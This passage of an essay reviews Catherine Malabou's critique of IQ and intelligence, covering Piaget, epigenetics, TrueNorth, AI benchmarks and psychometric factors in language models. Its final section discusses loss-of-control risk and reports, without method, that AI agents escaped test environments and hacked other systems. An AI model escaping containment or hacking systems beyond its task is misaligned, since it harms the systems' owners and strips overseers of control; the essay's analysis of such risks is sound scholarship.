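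Martin Heidegger, in the third row, argued in a 1967 lecture in Athens that modern science admits only what it can calculate and control. He said that cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and organisms, abolishes the difference between living beings and automatic machines, and that biologists look for life's programme in the genes. He saw this leading to the scientific breeding of human beings (pp. 49–51). Malabou then gives mental tests a "prime role" in the process, although Heidegger discusses only genes and cybernetics in the lines she quotes. This is a large inference, because a psychologist can score a vocabulary test without any theory of what life is.

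In the last dispute, Jacques Derrida criticises the defenders. He discusses Paul Valéry's *Monsieur Teste*, which opens with the boast "Stupidity is not my strong point". Teste has killed the puppet in himself, the part that says "Good day" and "How are you?" by reflex. Derrida finds the boast itself stupid, because it comes from an "I" that stubbornly claims to stand above all reflexes. Malabou concludes that intelligence becomes stupid whenever it takes itself as its object, whether as *g* or as intellect (pp. 51–52). This does not refute the philosophers' objection to IQ, since someone can be vain about his intellect and still be right that a test has missed something.

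### Why she leaves the formation

Malabou complains that philosophers have found no new argument since Bergson (pp. 39–40). She also says they are still fighting "a determinism that no longer exists" (p. 82), since biologists have given up the idea of a rigid genetic programme. Her own account of the five positions undermines the first complaint, because Canguilhem's question about who authorises the selectors owes little to Bergson's point about sensations. His question also still applies today, for example to companies that rank embryos by predicted IQ.

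She is more convincing when she objects that the defence leaves out the body. Philosophers who separate the intellect from biology write as if people could think without brains (p. 57). They fear that any biology of the mind will lead to eugenics. She replies that one can reject the hereditarians' errors and still treat intelligence as something a living body does (p. 58).

Her political objection comes from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. In *Pascalian Meditations* he compared philosophers' contempt for social science with the campaigns of conservative French writers, who set creative genius against the sociology of Émile Durkheim. The poet Paul Claudel was glad to escape the "horrible mechanisms" of thinkers like Durkheim. Malabou concludes that the philosophers' critique always plays into the hands of a kind of far right (p. 56). This history is a reason to be careful with the philosophers'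 argument, but it does not prove the argument false. Malabou judges the philosophers by their allies, much as she earlier judged intelligence tests by Galton's eugenics.

### Intelligence as a process

Malabou does not want to drop the question of intelligence, so she looks for thinkers who neither measured it as a quantity nor replaced it with intellect. One is Piaget, who held that intelligence is the outcome of development rather than a gift present at its start (p. 10). A child *assimilates* a new thing by handling it in a familiar way, and *accommodates* by changing that way when it fails. A baby who shakes everything she picks up will shake a cup of milk, spill it, and learn to hold it differently. Piaget called the continual rebalancing of assimilation and accommodation "equilibration". Through it, children develop mental operations that they can reverse. For example, a child has mastered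 addition only when she can also undo it by subtraction (p. 76). Equilibration has no fixed end, unlike the growth of the body (p. 69).

The American philosopher John Dewey saw intelligence as a method. People sense a problem, define it, think of a possible solution, reason out its consequences and check them by observation (p. 102). They draw on old habits but change them when the situation requires it. Dewey also considered intelligence collective, because people can make intelligent use of devices they could never have invented (p. 109). He disliked classes in which every pupil does the same thing at the same time, since the weaker ones come to accept a lasting inferiority (p. 111). Malabou connects his method to the brain with a passage about the central nervous system (pp. 107–108). Her endnote shows that George Herbert Mead, Dewey's friend and colleague, wrote the passage, so Dewey's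 own words contain less biology than she suggests.

Bourdieu's concept of "conditionability" provides a firmer link to the body. He defined it as "a natural capacity to acquire non-natural, arbitrary capacities" (p. 58). For example, every child has a body that can make some table manners second nature, whether French or not, though no child is born knowing them. The result is a *habitus*, a lasting set of dispositions. Malabou identifies conditionability with plasticity and locates it in the brain, where learning strengthens some connections and weakens others.

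*Catherine Malabou* (Sahd, 2025) explains that Malabou's concept of plasticity, which she first developed from Hegel, combines the powers to receive, give and destroy form. Something that takes on any shape is merely flexible. The distinction matters because a well-drilled soldier is also conditionable. Bourdieu himself warned that a state which has shaped people's habits of thought hardly needs to give them orders (p. 98). A neuroscientist who finds that training has altered the connections in someone's brain cannot tell from them whether the person is now freer or more obedient.

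### Three kinds of epigenesis

To show that biology is on her side, Malabou turns to epigenesis, but she moves between three processes that go by that name.

| Process | What changes | Can it pass to others? |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular epigenetics | Chemical marks that affect whether genes are active, without altering the DNA sequence | To daughter cells, and in some plants and animals to offspring |
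| Selection of synapses | Which connections between nerve cells survive | No, it ends with the individual |
| Piaget's epigenesis | Which mental operations a child can carry out | Only through upbringing and teaching |

The neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux, Malabou's source for the selection of synapses, argued that the young brain makes more connections than it needs and that experience helps to decide which ones last (pp. 63–64). Strong evidence supports such effects of experience. In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel closed one eye of newborn kittens for some months, and afterwards almost all the cells they tested in the visual cortex responded only to the other eye. This result does not depend on whether chemical marks pass from parent to offspring.

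Her main example of molecular epigenetics is a strain of mice with identical versions of the agouti gene. Some have brown fur and some yellow, depending on whether a chemical mark switches the gene off, and brown mothers have more brown young (pp. 61–62). The molecular and synaptic processes overlap, because nerve cells use chemical marks to regulate their genes during learning. But the colour of a mouse's fur doesn't explain how a child comes to understand subtraction. Piaget wrote only that the growth of mental operations was "rather closely comparable" to the growth of an embryo (p. 75), and psychologists have to study children to test that comparison.

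Malabou also moves too quickly from inheritance between cells to inheritance between parents and children. She notes that marks pass from one generation of cells to the next and infers that heredity involves far more than genes (p. 78). When a liver cell divides, its marks help keep the new cells liver cells, but this happens within one body. To reach a child, a mark must survive in an egg or sperm and then in the early embryo, and the body erases most marks at both stages.

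Her evidence that this happens in people is a 2014 magazine interview with Rachel Yehuda, who studies the families of Holocaust survivors (p. 177). *Holocaust Exposure Induced Intergenerational Effects on FKBP5 Methylation* (2016), a later paper by Yehuda and colleagues, compared 32 survivors and 22 of their adult children with eight parents and nine children from other Jewish families. At one site in a gene involved in the stress response, survivors had about 10 per cent more of a chemical mark than the other parents, while their children had about 8 per cent less than the other children. The differences run in opposite directions, so the children did not simply inherit their parents' mark. They had also grown up with traumatised parents, which may have affected them directly.

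Pregnancy makes inheritance even harder to prove. What happens to a pregnant woman can act directly on her foetus and, if the foetus is female, on the egg cells forming inside it. To show inheritance in such a case, researchers would have to find the mark in her great-grandchildren. *Epigenetic Signatures of Intergenerational Exposure to Violence in Three Generations of Syrian Refugees* (2025), by Connie Mulligan and colleagues, covered 131 people and reported 14 sites where marks differed in those whose grandmothers had lived through violence while pregnant with their mothers. But the violence may have acted directly on the egg cells from which these grandchildren developed. *A Critical View on Transgenerational Epigenetic Inheritance in Humans* (2018), by the geneticist Bernhard Horsthemke, points out that families also share genes, habits and culture, any of which can produce what looks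 like an inherited mark. The evidence in humans is therefore still weak, and neither Yehuda nor Mulligan was studying intelligence.

Malabou doesn't need inherited epigenetic marks to argue that education shapes the brain. They could even damage her case, because people can't choose their grandmother's traumas any more than her genes. Fournier objects that Malabou treats epigenetics as a chance for people to invent themselves, although it too can be deterministic, especially in medicine. For example, *Don't Blame the Mothers* (2014), by Sarah Richardson and colleagues, warned that exaggerated accounts of epigenetic research encourage people to blame pregnant women for their children's later health.

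She concedes part of this herself when she writes that the brain develops in constant interaction with a "genetic envelope" and that mental development involves some determinism (p. 77). A hereditarian can accept all of that and ask whether everyone has the same envelope. The twin studies suggest that people do not. Malabou doesn't say how much the envelope varies or how far education can take a child within it, but a dispute about IQ depends more on those questions than on whether intelligence is a process.

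### What is left to measure

Malabou writes that the biological side of intelligence no longer lends itself to strict measurement or to summary as a single factor, though scientists can still observe it with brain imaging (p. 66). Piaget, her main ally, was less hostile to tests. As a young man in Paris, he gave children Cyril Burt's reasoning tests at Simon's suggestion and became more interested in their wrong answers than in their scores. Although he criticized Binet's scale, he granted that mental-age tests give a quick estimate of a child's general level (pp. 69–70).

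Her view therefore allows psychologists to record which operations a child has mastered, where the child's reasoning fails and how much teaching helps. Malabou also welcomes the theory of the American psychologist Howard Gardner, who replaced general intelligence with at least seven kinds of intelligence, including musical and bodily (pp. 124–125). But in *Beyond g* (2006), Beth Visser and colleagues tested 200 adults on the kinds Gardner proposed and found that scores on most of the reasoning tests were correlated, as Spearman would have expected.

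Malabou also cannot stop other people from turning a description of development into a ranking. If most children master an operation at seven and one child masters it at nine, a tester can use that difference to assign a mental age. In *A Piagetian Test of General Intelligence* (1985), Lloyd Humphreys and colleagues added up the results of Piaget's tasks and found that the total correlated strongly with ordinary IQ scores.

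## What does the critique imply for the word "intelligence" in debates about AI?

Malabou's history of intelligence ends with machines, but she links her critique of IQ to AI only briefly. Early in the book she observes that the word "intelligence" covers both genius and machines (p. 8). She compares a gift to a motor, because both run by themselves. The comparison fits today's AI poorly, since a language model has no inborn gift. Its developers train it on vast amounts of text, adjusting the strengths of its internal connections, called weights, until it performs well.

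In a note, Malabou cites *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), in which the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gathered about seventy definitions, and she concludes that no single definition exists (p. 166). Legg and Hutter instead looked for what the definitions had in common and proposed one of their own, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

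She also suspects that the obsession with an "intelligence gene" has shifted to neurons (pp. 94–95). Her examples are the American BRAIN Initiative and the European Human Brain Project, whose founder, Henry Markram, planned to simulate a whole human brain by 2023. The project ended that year without doing so. The parallel is only partial, because the researchers looking for the gene wanted to know why people differ, while Markram wanted to copy what brains have in common. Simulating a piece of rat cortex does not rank people by intelligence.

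Malabou gives her broadest warning in her conclusion, where she says the age of automatic intelligence may turn out to be "a barely disguised version of the first" metamorphosis (p. 144). She mentions superintelligence, gene editing and the standardisation of thought in the same passage, but doesn't explain how AI would bring genetic fate back. She is more specific about television. In 2004 the head of the French channel TF1 said he sold advertisers free time in human brains, and she wonders whether such time is "a new avatar of the g factor" (p. 98). She worries that companies will value people by their capacity to pay attention.

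### The border she gave up

Malabou gave up her earlier view that plasticity separates brains from computers after reading about TrueNorth, an IBM chip. An ordinary computer stores data and calculates in separate units, but each of TrueNorth's 4,096 small cores does both. Together the cores imitate a million nerve cells and 256 million connections. Malabou decided that the chip is a synapse rather than an imitation of one (p. 83). She called her earlier conclusions "wrongheaded" (p. 82) and wrote that there was no difference between biological plasticity and technological flexibility (p. 92).

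IBM's TrueNorth chip cannot support that conclusion. On page 85 Malabou quotes Dharmendra Modha, who led the IBM team, as saying that they envisaged adding synaptic plasticity to a later generation of chips. TrueNorth therefore lacked the property she credited it with, and its users trained their networks on other computers before loading them onto it. AlphaGo, the Go program she mentions in her postscript, would have been a better example, because it ran on conventional processors and learned by changing its weights in software. She was right that machines can learn, but for the wrong reason. Developers still usually freeze a language model's weights before releasing it, whereas a brain keeps changing throughout life.

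In the postscript, dated April 2018, Malabou draws a new distinction between brains and machines. She argues that the better machines imitate brains, the more clearly the two differ in nature, partly because machines calculate so much faster (pp. 149–150). A reader may infer that a single scale of intelligence for people and machines makes little sense, but Malabou does not say so.

Malabou had already accepted such a scale. She describes AI as progressing from narrow systems, which handle specific tasks, to AGI (artificial general intelligence), which matches human abilities across most or all cognitive tasks, and then to superintelligence (pp. 87–88). She does not comment here on the word "general", which she attacked in her chapter on *g*. She calls superintelligent systems "endowed with subjectivity" and then quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definition requires only that they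 be "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" and leaves open whether they are conscious. She does not ask what is being measured when he calls them "smarter".

Fournier complains that Malabou seems to believe too easily in AI's promises, which he links to a neoliberal logic of performance and to risks for personal data. The TrueNorth episode supports him, as does her willingness to repeat the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast that machine intelligence would become indistinguishable from human intelligence in the 2020s (p. 90). But she also reports that nearly 800 neuroscientists signed a letter criticising the cost and results of Markram's work (p. 94), and Fournier was reviewing the French edition, which lacked the postscript and its attacks on Elon Musk and Facebook. AI has since advanced so quickly that faith in its technical promises looks less naive than it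 did in 2018, though that does not answer his questions about who benefits.

Malabou has returned to AI in lectures and interviews, whose published descriptions focus on politics and language rather than IQ. In April 2023 the University of Oregon (2023) advertised a talk by her on the "anarchist potential" of AI and the internet. That November she spoke in New York on how to respond to "responding systems like ChatGPT", according to Germany.info's *Catherine Malabou Lecture* (2023). The abstract for the New York talk begins with the nineteenth-century scientific notion of intelligence and ends with a "super AI" whose political implications she wanted to show. A podcast interview, Disintegrator's *Spirit* (2025), covered AI, education and the autonomy of language from its human speakers.

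### What AI researchers took from psychometrics

AI researchers have meanwhile borrowed ideas from the science of mental testing. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter turned their definition into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent, which may be a person, an animal or a program, and Υ(π) is its intelligence. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length of the shortest computer program that produces that environment, so simpler environments count for more.

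Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one with K equal to 3 and a complex one with K equal to 5. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earns 0.8 in the simple environment and 0.2 in the complex one scores 0.8/8 + 0.2/32, or about 0.106. An agent with the opposite results scores 0.05. By this formula, the first agent is about twice as intelligent, although someone who valued difficult work more might rate the second higher.

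No one can calculate the score exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. The program's length also depends on the programming language, and Jan Leike and Hutter himself showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the choice of language can change the ranking of agents so much that the measure is "entirely subjective". Legg and Hutter defined what they wanted to measure, so Malabou's complaint about measurement without definition does not apply to them. But her objection to Galton does, because their formula counts only success.

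The first version of *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), a study of OpenAI's model GPT-4 by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, uses the definition of intelligence from a controversial statement, *Mainstream Science on Intelligence*. The psychologist Linda Gottfredson wrote the statement in 1994, during the dispute over *The Bell Curve*, and 51 other researchers signed it. It describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience. It also states that IQ tests measure intelligence well and that genes contribute more than environment to differences between individuals.

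Bubeck and colleagues dropped the citation from a later version. They had not needed its claims about genes, and they did not calculate a *g* for GPT-4 or rely on an IQ test. They mostly invented tasks, such as writing code that draws a unicorn, and looked at how the model handled them. This method was closer to Piaget's study of children's answers than to Terman's test scoring.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues made fuller use of psychometrics in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They tested for it using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which arranges human abilities in layers, with narrow skills at the bottom, broad abilities above them and, in Carroll's version, *g* at the top. They scored ten broad abilities out of ten points each.

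| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total out of 100** | **27** | **57** |

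The total depends on giving each ability equal weight. GPT-5 scored 29 out of 30 on knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but 8 out of 30 on the three kinds of memory. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that a total could mislead, since a system with 90 points and no ability to store memories would have a kind of amnesia. Their list of separate scores is therefore more useful than the overall percentage. Their total is also not a *g*, because they added up points without examining whether the abilities are correlated.

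### A general factor in machines

Other researchers have looked for a general factor in AI models' performance, as Spearman did with schoolchildren. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), the research institute Epoch AI found one dominant dimension of general capability in models' results on many tests. A second dimension distinguished models that were good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics, a pattern typical of Anthropic's Claude models. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) tested 591 language models on twelve tests and also found a strong general factor, together with a narrower one for knowledge and reading. Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023) studied 29 models on 27 tasks and preferred to explain the results with three factors, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

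The finding does not prove that the models contain a single thing called intelligence. Many models on public leaderboards are variants of a few originals, which can exaggerate the pattern. The result also depends on which systems researchers include. A dedicated chess program beats every language model at chess but cannot answer questions about history, so a sample full of such programs would produce a much weaker general factor.

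AI researchers can investigate what causes a general factor more easily than psychologists can, because they can train the same design at two sizes, or on two amounts of data, and compare the results. Larger models with more training tend to do better on most tests at once. Ilić (2023) reported a correlation of 0.49 between a model's size and its score on the general factor, which means the two share about a quarter of their variance. A general factor in machines may partly reflect how much computing and data their makers could afford.

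### What carries over from IQ

Reification is an easy mistake to repeat with AI test scores. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a test made up of small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. A model plays them through a setup, the software that connects it to the games. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent in the standard one, according to an ARC Prize Foundation statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Each score measures how a model and a setup perform together, not a quantity of intelligence inside the model.

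The choice of setup even changes the ranking. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent in the standard setup. That is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's score in the standard setup but lower than Astra's score in the adapted one. The achievement is still real, because the best models scored under 1 per cent when the test came out in March 2026, and eight months later one of them could solve all of it with suitable software.

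Giving an AI an IQ score is a plainer mistake. In 2025 the website Tracking AI reported that OpenAI's model o3 scored 136 on a public test from Mensa Norway but 116 on questions kept off the internet. The public questions, or very similar ones, may have been in the model's training data. An IQ score also compares a person with others of the same age, and a language model has no age group. Psychologists trust IQ tests because people who do well on them tend to do well at other things, but they would have to show that the same is true of machines.

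Malabou's preference for process over quantity has a counterpart in AI research. François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise a system's skill by training it on more data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. This definition is closer to Piaget's and Dewey's views than to Spearman's, but it led to a test with a percentage score.

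Malabou's critique of inherited intelligence does not apply to AI models, because they do not have parents or genes. Developers build new models from old ones, but they can also retrain a model or start again. A model's abilities may stay fixed after its release, but inheritance is not the reason. Malabou's fear that the first metamorphosis will return in disguise is therefore better founded for embryo screening than for AI.

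### Critics who link AGI to IQ

Stephen Cave's *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020) makes a connection to AI that Malabou leaves undeveloped. Cave traces how men and European colonisers used claims of superior intelligence to justify ruling over others. He suggests that people who equate intelligence with dominance will expect a more intelligent machine to dominate them. This may explain why the fear appeals to them, but the history doesn't show that the fear is wrong.

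In *Making Intelligence*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and Leif Hancox-Li (2023) compare AI tests with IQ tests. Designers of both must decide which tasks matter, and Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that this decision always involves values. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, give hearing as many points as mathematics and give physical skill none. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li want designers to record such choices openly. Their proposal does not depend on any claim about eugenics, and it would help readers of the Astra scores as much as readers of an IQ report.

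Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres (2024) go further in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. They argue that the pursuit of AGI grew out of a family of movements, including transhumanism and longtermism, with roots in Anglo-American eugenics. Like Malabou in her case against intelligence tests, they judge an idea partly by its origins. They also argue, independently of this history, that engineers can't properly test a system meant to do everything, because it has no specific intended use to test against. They recommend building systems for defined tasks instead.

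A defender of arguments about AI risk can reply that they do not depend on *g*. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith asks whether AI systems will outperform people at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking and persuasion, and whether they will make plans and understand their situation. A system could meet these conditions even if the word "intelligence" turned out to be useless. Whether a program can break into a bank's computers is a question of fact, even if critics dispute which tasks belong in a test of intelligence.

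The reply works less well for the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI designs better AI until it far surpasses people. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers concluded that the argument can do without a single measure of intelligence, but requires some ability that helps machines build successors with more of that ability. Other important abilities must also grow along with it. Whether they do is a question about correlations, like Spearman's, that researchers have to test. The general factors found across language models give some support to the claim that they do, though a correlation among today's models may not hold for machines that design their own successors.

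### Machines that escape control

In her postscript, Malabou distinguishes two ways of losing control (p. 153). In the first, machines break away from human control and conquer us, which she dismisses as a "science-fiction scenario that makes no sense". In the second, which she recommends, people give up their competitive drive for power and govern AI together. She accuses technology leaders of spreading the first story to protect their own position, and points out that Musk predicted disasters while helping to found OpenAI and starting Neuralink, a company that connects brains to computers (p. 152). Yet her introduction lists the destruction of humanity through AI among the reasons for resistance (p. 16).

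Malabou's argument about motives does not rule out the danger, since a businessman may exaggerate a real one for profit. Her critique of IQ does not help her argument either, because a program can get past a security barrier whether or not *g* is real. Her treatment of intelligent systems as mere instruments of human impulses (p. 154) also fits poorly with her statement that neural networks "produce their own rules" (p. 148). A system that forms its own rules could carry out a task in a way its makers never intended, without any desire for power.

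People have since lost control of AI systems on a small scale. In December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. This is far from the conquest of humanity, but it shows that Malabou was wrong to say that the idea of losing control of AI makes no sense.

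Malabou is more convincing when she asks for international law and public participation, so that private companies would not settle such questions alone (pp. 158–161). The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) that some lawyers think European law doesn't cover tests of AI agents because it exempts research. If they are right, the companies still decide how securely to contain the agents they test.
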